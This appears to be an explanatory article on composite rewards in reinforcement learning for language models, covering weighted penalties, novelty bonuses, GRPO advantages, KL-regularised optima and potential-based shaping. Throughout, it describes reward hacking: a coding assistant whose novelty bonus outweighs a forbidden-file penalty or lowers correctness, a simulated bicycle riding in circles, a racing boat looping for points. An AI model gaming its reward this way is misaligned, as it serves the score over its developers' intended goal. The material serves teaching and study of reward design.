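# Composite rewards for language models: how added penalties and bonuses change what is optimised

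## How several reward terms become one training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use it on large language models after the models have learned to predict text. The score, or reward, is a single number, but it usually reflects several concerns, such as whether the answer was right, short enough and within the rules, and whether it tried anything new. A composite reward is the sum of terms for these concerns, and training raises that sum. Designers add terms because a model learns slowly from a bare right-or-wrong score, or because that score leaves out something they care about. Each added term can also change which behaviour scores best.

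In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that fixed weighted sums are the usual way to balance competing aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. They also warn that each added component gives the trained model something new to exploit.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. After an action the environment may give a reward, and the return is the total of those rewards over a whole run. Textbook definitions often reduce later rewards by a discount factor, but for language models this factor is nearly always 1, which leaves the rewards unchanged. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

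A language model fits this scheme fairly naturally. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (word fragments) written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old one with that token appended, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. Rewards are typically zero until the response ends and is scored with a test suite, an answer key or a second model. If that final score is the only reward, the return is a single number R(x, y) for the whole response y to the prompt x (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

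Cameron Wolfe describes a simplification in a 2026 overview that treats the prompt as the starting state and the entire response as one action, which receives one reward and ends the episode. The arithmetic below uses this simplification. It suits a model that answers once better than an agent that runs commands for an hour, because an agent's early actions help determine the states it meets later.

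### The sum, with a coding assistant as the example

Suppose a coding assistant receives a request to repair a function that misreads dates. The environment reward E is 1 if the repaired program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. The designers also want to keep the assistant out of certain files and to discourage rambling, so they add two constraint penalties. C₁ is 1 when the response edits a forbidden file. C₂ counts the thousands of tokens by which the response overshoots a length limit. Finally, they would like the assistant to explore, so they add a history-based bonus B, which is 1 when the approach differs from everything the model tried on this request before. The composite reward is

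R = E − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ + wB

where λ₁, λ₂ and w are the weights. With the invented values λ₁ = 0.3, λ₂ = 0.1 and w = 0.2, some possible responses score as follows.

| Response | Environment reward | Penalties | Bonus | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New approach, passes | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Familiar approach, passes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| New approach, passes, 2,000 tokens too long | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
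| New approach, passes, edits a forbidden file | 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| New approach, fails | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Familiar approach, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights determine how much of one term offsets another. Here the novelty bonus offsets 2,000 surplus tokens, or two thirds of the penalty for a forbidden edit. If the designers raise w to 0.35, the bonus exceeds that penalty, and a new approach that edits a forbidden file scores 1.05, above the familiar, rule-abiding repair at 1.0. Novelty then outranks the file rule, although nobody decided that it should.

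The bonus applies only to new approaches, so once the model has tried one, an identical response earns 0.2 less on the next attempt. The penalties and the test score do not depend on earlier attempts.

### From a score to an update

The most common training methods for language models are policy-gradient methods. They sample a response, score it, and compute, for each of its tokens, which small change to the model's parameters would make that token more probable. They then adjust the parameters in that direction, scaled by the score. If every score is positive, every sampled response is pushed towards being more likely, which makes learning noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline such as the average score. The remainder is called the advantage. Responses become more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it.

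*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes how a working language-model system turns its reward terms into a training signal. The system combines correctness and penalties into one total R, subtracts a learned baseline b, and multiplies the log-probability of every token in the response by the advantage A = R − b. The separate terms therefore affect training only through their total. In the table, the plain familiar repair and the new but overlong one both score 1.0 for unrelated reasons, so with the same baseline they have the same advantage.

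Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline more cheaply. Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they sampled 64 responses to each mathematics question and compared them with one another. For a response with reward r in such a group,

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token of the response receives that same value. Take a group of four from the table: new and passing (1.2), familiar and passing (1.0), new and failing (0.2), familiar and failing (0). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.51, so the advantages are +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. Without the bonus they would have been +1, +1, −1 and −1. The bonus has separated two equally correct repairs, and it has also softened the blow to a failure because the failure was original.

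The division also inflates advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### How much a bonus of 0.2 is worth

Whether 0.2 is a large bonus depends on what stands against it. In many training runs one opposing force is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write q(y | x) for the reference model's probability of response y and p(y | x) for the trained policy's. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from p, of log(p/q). Training then maximises

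average of R(x, y) − β × KL(p, q)

where β sets the strength of the charge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short enough to give. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has it in a few lines. Fix a prompt. The probabilities p(y) must add up to 1, so attach a multiplier m to that condition, differentiate with respect to p(y), and set the result to zero:

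R(y) − β(log(p(y)/q(y)) + 1) + m = 0

Everything except p, q and R is constant across responses, so log p(y) equals log q(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials,

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, take the reference probability, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and renormalise. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, includes a proof that no other distribution does as well. The objective equals β times (log Z minus the KL divergence from the candidate to this solution), and that divergence is zero only when the two coincide. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and with work in control theory from 2005 and 2007.

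Now compare two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both and drops out of the ratio:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = q(y₁)/q(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

Adding a bonus b to y₁ alone multiplies its odds relative to every other response by exp(b/β). With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the value in Wolfe's example code, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. If the reference model takes an unusual approach in 10% of its correct repairs of the date function, the odds of that approach are 1 to 9. Giving it a bonus of 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a test pass, raises those odds to roughly 0.82 to 1, a probability of 45%.

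The same calculation gives the effect of a penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalty of 0.3 for editing a forbidden file divides the odds by about 20, while a test pass, worth 1, multiplies them by about 22,000. β matters as much as b. At 0.04, the KL coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, a raw bonus of 0.2 would multiply the odds by 148. That figure shows how sensitive the factor is to β, but it does not describe an actual GRPO run, because GRPO rescales rewards before it uses them. The formula also describes the best policy among all conceivable ones, and a real run with a finite model and budget may stop well short of that policy or end up at a different one.

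The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each term in a composite reward multiplies the policy's probabilities by its own factor. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this to describe faulty rewards, which it writes as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. The spurious feature tilts the policy by an extra factor, which remains however well the acceptability term works.

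A reward term that depends only on the prompt x, and not on the response y, has no effect on training. Suppose the designers add 0.2 to the reward for every response to requests that they label hard. The factor exp(0.2/β) then multiplies the weight of every response to such a prompt, and it multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. The bonus also cancels in GRPO, because adding 0.2 to every score in a group raises the mean by 0.2 and leaves each score's deviation from the mean unchanged. Designers who hoped the bonus would improve responses to hard requests would see the average reward rise with no change in behaviour.

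### Same winner, broken tie, new winner

An added term can leave the best behaviour unchanged. The prompt-only bonus does this because it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Potential-based shaping does it for tasks with many steps, by giving each state a score and adding the change in that score to the reward at each step. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) restates the proof for language-model agents, which shows that the changes over a full run add up to a constant that no policy can influence.

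An added term can also choose among behaviours that the main reward scores equally. Right-or-wrong rewards leave many such ties. Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy earns a perfect score whether it always produces the first valid output or uses all three. The KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of policies closer to the reference model. As its weight β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with the invalid outputs removed and the other probabilities rescaled to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. With a bonus of 0.2 on the first output and β = 0.1, the split becomes about 0.65, 0.19 and 0.16. The bonus changes how often each valid output appears, but the overall chance of a valid output stays about the same.

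Dymetman cautions that when a real model cannot represent the ideal mixture, a small β tends to push it towards a handful of valid outputs instead. Some recent work drops the KL penalty altogether, which sets β to 0. As β approaches 0, the formula's factor exp(b/β) grows without limit for any positive bonus b, so among otherwise tied responses, those with the bonus receive all the probability.

Third, the added term can change which behaviour scores highest. For the coding assistant, passing earns 1 more than failing, so as long as the added terms together vary by less than 1, every passing response outscores every failing one. The added terms then only affect the ranking within each group. The length penalty breaks this condition because it has no cap. A correct repair that runs 12,000 tokens over the limit scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a short failure scores 0. If every correct repair for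 a hard request is that long, a short failure scores higher than any of them.

Changing the environment reward can have the same result even if every weight stays fixed. If the assistant earns partial credit of 0.05 for each of 20 tests it passes, the novelty bonus of 0.2 becomes worth four tests. A new approach that passes 17 tests then scores 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05, while a familiar approach that passes all 20 scores 1.00.

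Yi and Song prove that there are tasks where a bonus for a given action changes which policy is optimal. Their system is a controller that picks a language-model agent's next operation from a short list including "draft", "check", "revise" and "submit". They also show that rewarding checks directly may favour unnecessary ones. They therefore gave no bonuses for particular actions and trained the controller on task results alone.

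### Misspecification and reward hacking

Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say it occurs whenever the reward in use fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits this fault, raising the composite reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal, or damages it.

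Both ideas took their current form in 2022, before language models were the main concern. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and sorted the faults into three types. A reward may measure the wrong quantity for the right concept (average speed instead of commuting time), measure the right quantity over too small an area, or include the right terms with the wrong weights, which they called misweighting. Their example of the third type is a traffic reward that should combine commuting time with acceleration (a proxy for carbon emissions) but penalises acceleration too little. The coding assistant's reward has the same fault if its designers would never accept a forbidden edit in return for some novelty and 0.1 of reward.

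Misweighting was the milder fault in their results. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, but in only one of the four misweighted ones, a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes. Four cases is a small sample, and the count depends on how harm is judged. Their summary lists the misweighted Atari game as harmless, but longer training there first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

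*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the first reward and lowers the second. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable by this definition. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer.

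Skalse and colleagues proved that when all randomised policies are considered, two rewards pass this test as a safe pair only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. They also proved that less trivial safe pairs exist for finite sets of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition to that theorem to exclude a degenerate case.

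Because a language model is a randomised policy, a bonus that only breaks ties between single responses can outweigh a lower pass rate on average. Suppose the coding assistant's reward has no penalties but keeps the novelty bonus of 0.2. A policy that always uses the familiar approach and always passes averages 1.0. A second policy that always finds a new approach and passes 90% of the time averages 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Training that moves from the first policy to the second raises the composite reward but makes the assistant worse at its job. The best policy always finds a new approach and always passes, scoring 1.2, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

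So nearly any composite reward is hackable in this sense, and a designer can't tell from the label alone whether to worry. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative, because it counts a reward as hackable if a harmful step exists, whether or not training will take it. Under the more lenient threshold in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison. If the assistant passed 60% of its tests before training, policy two's 90% is an improvement and does not count as reward hacking. If it passed 95%, the bonus has lowered correctness by five percentage points, and the loss is not visible in the composite reward.

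## A bicycle that rode in circles: which bonuses leave the goal unchanged

Some shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged however large their weight. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the general form of such terms in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) and traced several well-known failures of added rewards to terms of a different form. One such failure, in 1998, involved a simulated bicycle.

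### The bonus for heading towards the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. Balancing was hard enough by itself. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a version in which the only feedback was a punishment for falling over. At each moment the program received the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. In one run, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. The program fell about 500 times, on average, before it could stay upright.

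A beginner like this will not reach a distant goal by luck. *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2004) later used the same task, with the goal 1 km away and the ride ending as soon as the bicycle leaned more than 12 degrees (π/15 radians). A reward for arriving would hardly ever come, so the program would have nothing to learn from.

Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus for driving towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish the program for driving away from it, and the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides about the 1999 theorem, quotes their explanation that the reward function did in fact reward circling. Other accounts differ. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, says the designers rewarded the bicycle for balancing, but the passage in Klassen's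 slides makes clear that the bonus was for direction.

Some invented numbers show why circling was rewarded. Suppose the program earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A straight ride of 1 km earns 1,000 points and then ends. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it 60 metres away on the other, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps, or 3.2 km, the circling bicycle has earned more than the straight ride can, and it can keep going. The straight ride earns about three times as many points per metre, so circling earns more in total only because the ride never ends.

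The problem goes away if the program also loses a point for every metre it moves away from the goal. A lap then gains 60 points and loses 60, while the straight ride still earns 1,000. Randløv and Alstrøm report that they later solved the combined task.

### Loops that earn a profit

Parr's slides describe a robot that plays soccer. Its designers want goals, but a beginner seldom scores, so they add a reward for getting the ball. The robot learns to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to shoot. If a goal is worth 10 points and a touch 0.1, a hundred touches are worth as much as a goal and are much easier to get.

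OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race and trained a system to raise it. The system found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

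DeepMind (2020) calls the boat's targets a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score and the only reward the system received. Removing them would therefore have left the boat with no reward at all, whereas the bicycle circled only because of an added bonus. A bonus that preserves the best policy would not have helped the boat either, because circling was the best policy under the game's score. The designers would have had to replace the environment reward. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or adding human judgements of how well each run went.

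In all these cases the system can return to where it started with more reward than it had before. In Klassen's example, a bicycle starts at the left end of a row of four places and can move one place right or left, losing 1 point each time. From the fourth place it can move on to the goal, which gives 100 points. To speed up learning, the designers add 3 points for each move to the right. In a second version they also deduct 3 points for each move to the left.

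| Reward | Move right | Move left | Right and back again | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| +3 for moving right | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| +3 for right, −3 for left | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the one-sided bonus, every trip to the right and back earns 1 point. Under a limit of 1,000 moves, a bicycle that makes this trip 498 times and heads for the goal at the last moment earns 604 points, compared with 106 for going straight to the goal. With the two-sided bonus, the same trip loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

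Discounting can make a loop with a positive total score lower than going straight to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, shuttling for ever scores about 51 points and the direct ride about 103. At 0.999, shuttling scores about 501 and the direct ride about 106. Language models are usually trained without discounting, so a loop with a positive total keeps adding reward until the run reaches its length limit.

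### Paying for a change in potential

The two-sided bonus is an example of the form that Ng and colleagues found. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the system moves from state s to the next state s′, they add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the environment reward, where γ is the discount factor. In the row of four places the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has a potential of 9, and γ is 1. A move to the right raises the potential by 3, a move to the left lowers it by 3, and the last step to the goal leaves it where it was.

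The proof consists of adding up the bonuses. Take a run of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and discount each bonus in the same way as any other reward:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes the same amount away. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same cancellation works for a run of any length T, and the total is

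γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the last state has a potential of zero, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(first state), which the system's choices cannot change. For tasks that never end, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must be bounded, so that the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks towards zero as the run continues.

Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount. The best policy remains the best, and every other policy falls short of it by the same margin as before. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely reaches the optimum. This holds for potentials of any size. Multiplying them by a thousand would not change the ranking of the policies, whereas the novelty bonus for the coding assistant in the previous section was harmless only below a certain weight.

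Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount factor, γ, out of the formula. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a system enters a state with a potential of 10, waits there, and then finishes the task in a state with a potential of 0. Under the correct formula, it earns 9 on entering, loses 1 for each step it waits, and loses 10 on leaving. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero however long it waits. Without γ in the formula, the system earns 10 on entering, loses nothing while it waits, and loses 10 on leaving, but that loss is discounted more the longer it waits. The total is 1 if it leaves at once and about 6.9 if it waits ten steps, so the bonus rewards delay. When γ is 1, the two formulas are identical.

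A good potential estimates how much reward is still to come. Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where each step carries a penalty of 1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, going in a random direction otherwise. A system that heads straight for the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares per step, so a goal 8 squares away is about 10 steps off. They therefore set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A step that brings the system one square closer then earns a bonus of 1.25, and a step that takes it one square farther away loses 1.25. With the step penalty included, the totals are +0.25 and −2.25. The system thus gets immediate feedback on whether a step was good, instead of having to wait for the end of the run.

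### Why other forms carry a risk

Ng and colleagues also proved that designers need this form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same, unless they know something more about the task. For any shaping term of another form, there is some task whose best policy it changes.

The reason is clearest with a discount factor of 1. Suppose two routes lead from state A to state B, and the bonuses total 5 on the first and 3 on the second. If a task's environment reward is 1 higher on the second route, that route is better, but adding the bonuses makes the first route's total 1 higher. To leave the best route unchanged in every possible task, a shaping term must add the same total on every route between the same two states. The designers can then pick a starting state, define the potential of every other state as the total bonus on the way there, and recover each bonus as a difference between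 two potentials. A loop is the case where A and B are the same state. Staying put adds no bonus, so the bonuses around a loop must total zero.

A bonus also fails this standard if it adds up to a loss around a loop. If a security robot is meant to patrol a building, a bonus that totals −2 per round may lead it to stop patrolling.

A term that breaks the rule can still do well in a particular task. Martin trained the bicycle with a reward that penalised the square of the angle between its heading and the goal, plus ten times the square of its lean. This reward depends on the bicycle's state, not on a change in potential, so choosing it relied on knowledge of the task rather than on the theorem. It discourages circling because a bicycle riding in a circle points away from the goal for much of each lap. Over a full turn the squared angle averages about 3.3, against 0 for a straight ride. Martin's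 controller learned to ride without falling after 40 to 60 falls, and soon afterwards it rode directly to the goal in close to the shortest possible time.

### The potential at the end of a run

The guarantee depends on the last state. If runs can end in states with different potentials, the term Φ(last state) stays in the total, and the policy can influence that term.

Return to the bicycle, and let the potential be the number of metres it has gained on the goal since the start. A ride that ends in a fall 700 metres along keeps 700 points, and one that ends after 50 metres keeps 50. The designers may like this, since it rewards a good attempt. It is nevertheless a new objective. A reckless rider who always gets 700 metres and always falls now beats a careful one who reaches the goal half of the time and otherwise falls at once, unless arriving is worth more than 400 points by itself. (The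 careful rider averages 500 points of progress.)

With a final potential of zero, the last step subtracts all the bonus points that the earlier steps added. The bicycle that falls after 700 metres loses 700 points as it hits the ground. One that arrives loses its 1,000 points on the final step and keeps only the environment reward for arriving. This condition leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, although it can look perverse to someone reading the rewards one at a time, since the bicycle that got furthest loses the most points on its last step.

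When γ is 1, all endings only need to have the same potential. Klassen's row of places has only one ending, the goal, so a potential of 9 there does no harm because it adds 9 points to every completed ride. When γ is below 1, the final potential has to be zero, because discounting makes any other constant add less to longer runs. With γ at 0.99, a final potential of 10 adds 9.0 to a run of 10 steps and 3.7 to a run of 100, so it favours early endings.

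A time limit also ends a run. If the program stops a run after 1,000 steps and leaves the current potential in the total, the system is rewarded for being in a high-potential state at that point, whether or not it can finish the task from there.

### Faster learning towards the same goal

Bonuses that always add up to a constant can still help a learner. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained why for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping bonuses with one that receives none but starts with each state's potential added to every table entry for that state. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections to their tables throughout learning.

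For example, suppose γ is 1 and the system moves from a state with a potential of 5 to one with a potential of 8, with no environment reward. The first learner's table starts at zero, so it expected 0 and receives a bonus of 3, an error of 3. The second learner expected 5 from the old state and now expects 8 from the new one, so its error is also 3. Wiewiora proved by induction that the errors continue to match.

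The two learners' tables differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in a given state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend on the differences between the actions' values, so the learners also behave alike. A potential therefore amounts to a first guess about which states are valuable, which the learner corrects with experience.

The potential cannot change which policy is best, but it can determine whether the system finds that policy in the time available. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks in which the system has to find a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, the time to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, it grows only polynomially, at least where actions have predictable results, because the system keeps trying places whose estimates experience has not yet lowered.

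Wiewiora proved the equivalence only for Q-learning but noted that it extends to related methods, including Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle. Most language models are trained with policy-gradient methods, which don't need a table of action values. With these methods, the effect of a potential depends on how training divides the credit for a response.

### One score for the whole response

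For a language model, where each state is the prompt plus the text written so far, a designer might take as the potential a second model's estimate, after every paragraph, of how likely the reasoning is to reach the right answer. With γ at 1, the bonuses for a complete response add up to

Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt)

The second part is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it has no effect on training, like the bonus for hard requests in the previous section.

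Suppose first that the finished response keeps its potential, so that Φ(finished response) is the second model's score for the whole text. The differences between paragraphs then add up to one extra reward, equal to that score. A response with a final score of 0.9 gains 0.2 over one with a score of 0.7, and at β = 0.1 this multiplies its relative odds by 7.4, as would a novelty bonus of the same size. The best policy is now the best one for the environment reward and the score combined. If the second model gives higher scores to confident prose, training will favour it.

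In this case, the theorem preserves much less than the original ranking. Two responses that end with the same potential keep their order. A correct response also stays ahead of an incorrect one as long as the verdict never scores the incorrect one higher by more than the reward for correctness. Any ordinary bonus must meet the same condition, which designers have to check with the actual weights. A proof that cites Ng and colleagues for such a term shows that the step-by-step bonuses add no distortion beyond the final verdict, but not whether the verdict itself changes the best response.

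If the designers instead set the final potential to zero, the term adds −Φ(prompt) to the reward of every response. When training gives each response a single advantage, as basic GRPO does, this constant cancels. The updates are then the same as they would have been without the term, even though a second model has to run on every paragraph.

A potential that ends at zero can therefore help only when training assigns credit step by step. Suppose an assistant makes two attempts at the date-reading function from the previous section, and finds the faulty line in both. In the first, it then writes a patch, submits it and passes the tests, for a reward of 1. In the second, it deletes a function that the program needs, submits the result and fails. Let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.3 once the assistant has found the line, 0.6 with a good patch in place, 0.1 after the deletion and 0 at the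 end. The table gives the total reward from each step to the end of the run, which a step-by-step method might use to credit that step.

| Step | Without the potential | With the potential |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt: find the line | 1 | 1 |
| First attempt: write the patch | 1 | 0.7 |
| First attempt: submit | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second attempt: find the line | 0 | 0 |
| Second attempt: delete the function | 0 | −0.3 |
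| Second attempt: submit | 0 | −0.1 |

Each figure in the last column is the original figure minus the potential of the state in which the assistant took the step, so the potential acts as a baseline that varies by state. Once the assistant has found the line, 0.3 is subtracted from the figure for every possible next step, and the patch still scores a full point more than the deletion. If the potential is a fair estimate of the chance of success, the remainder mostly reflects the step itself, and training needs fewer examples to tell good steps from bad ones.

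This holds only if the credit for a step includes everything that follows. A simpler scheme might credit each step only with its immediate bonus. The deletion would get its −0.2 straight away, but nearly every step would be judged by the potential, and the test result would count only at submission. The assistant would learn to score well with the second model, and the updates would lack the cancellation that protects the environment reward.

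Yi and Song's HarnessMDP, the system in which a controller chooses an agent's next operation, is a published use that meets the end condition. Their version of the theorem sets the potential of the final state to zero, so the ranking of policies does not change. With an invented direct bonus of 0.05 for each check of a draft, 20 checks would add as much reward as a completed task worth 1. A potential avoids this by assigning 0.05 to every state in which the current draft has passed a check and 0 to all other states. The first check adds 0.05, and a second check of the same draft adds nothing because the state was already a checked one. Revising the draft makes it unchecked again and subtracts 0.05, and submitting a checked draft also subtracts 0.05. The bonuses add up to zero by the end, whatever order the controller drafts, checks and revises in.

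They also add up to zero for a controller that never checks. If a run received only one advantage, the term would teach the controller nothing about checking and could help only through credit for individual operations.

### Terms that agree on the best response

A second kind of safe term needs no potentials. Suppose some response earns both the highest possible environment reward and the highest possible value of the added term. With any positive weight on that term, only responses that reach both maxima get the highest composite reward, so the best responses under the composite reward are also best for the task. *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of language models that plan trips, is an example. A plan that satisfies every requirement gets full marks for the whole and for each part, so partial credit does not conflict with the final goal.

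This guarantee is weaker than the one for potentials because it covers only the top-ranked responses. Partial credit can put the rest in almost any order. A plan that meets nine of ten requirements may score 0.9 even though the traveller cannot use it, and a model that reliably produces such plans may gain little reward by trying something riskier.

It also fails when no response can satisfy every term. Suppose a traveller asks for three nights in a private room for at most $400, and the cheapest private room costs $150 a night. The reward adds 0.4 for the right number of nights, 0.3 for keeping to the budget and 0.3 for a private room. The possible responses score as follows.

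| Response | Nights | Budget | Room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nights, private room, $450 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Three nights, shared room, within budget | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two nights, private room, $300 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Explains that the request is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a traveller's request is impossible, no single response scores best on every term, so the weights determine which of their wishes the model ignores. An honest explanation that the request cannot be met scores lowest, although many designers would want that response. A reward for a complete plan does not help, because no plan can earn it. The designers would need to identify impossible requests and score them by a different rule.

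A request that is possible but beyond the model's ability has much the same effect. If the model never produces a perfect plan during training, it can't learn from that plan's high score, so it learns from how its imperfect plans are ranked. Designers most want to give partial credit on harder tasks, where the guarantee about the best response is least useful for predicting what training will do.

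### Milestones and payments per step

A small bonus can outweigh the main reward if the model can collect it repeatedly. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the tests, plus 0.01 for each command that looks useful. An agent that issues 200 such commands and then fails the tests receives 2, twice as much as one that solves the problem immediately. Only the length of the run limits the total bonus, so the agent has a reason to make the run longer.

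A milestone that pays only once has a fixed maximum. Ng and colleagues built milestones into a potential for a second grid task, in which the system had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. With n flags collected, the potential in Klassen's slides is

Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t

where t estimates the number of steps it would take to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential is −36 at the start. Each flag raises it by 8, up to −4 after the fourth, and arriving at the goal brings it to 0. Going back to a flag earns nothing, because the state includes a record of the flags already collected. Without such a record the program could not tell a first visit from a tenth. Potentials that depend on a longer history raise further questions, which belong with the bonuses for untried answers in the next section.

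In this grid, every completed run ends at the goal with all the flags, so they all collect the same 36 points. A coding agent, however, can end its run by submitting a program that does not work. Suppose it earns 1 for a pass and bonuses of 0.2 each for reproducing the fault, writing a new test and explaining the cause, and keeps the bonuses even if the repair fails. A failed run can then earn at most 0.6, which is less than the 1 for a pass. But an agent that always completes the three milestones and passes half of the time averages 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, while one that goes straight to the repair and passes 90% of the time averages 0.9. If every successful repair required all three milestones, the second agent would also collect the bonuses whenever it passed, and would average at least 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44.

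## Bonuses for answers the model has not tried before

A potential helps most when designers can tell which states are promising. On a hard mathematics problem, they may only be able to check whether the final answer is right. If a model never finds the right answer, all its attempts score 0, so under GRPO they all have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A novelty bonus rewards an answer or a line of reasoning for being new, whether or not it is right, so the model can learn from differences in reward even when every attempt is wrong.

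### What a look around is worth

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024), which presents a theory of such bonuses, gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21 points. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of offering meals worth 150 points each and otherwise offers nothing. The caterpillar loses 5 points each time it moves between the plants. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 420 points, while moving to the bush and staying there, whatever it holds, is worth 280 on average. A caterpillar that compares only these two plans never leaves the weed, even though trying the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600 on average.

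The extra 180 points come from acting on what the caterpillar learns. Most reinforcement learning methods compare fixed policies and leave out the value of such learning. A bonus for visiting new places can make up for this.

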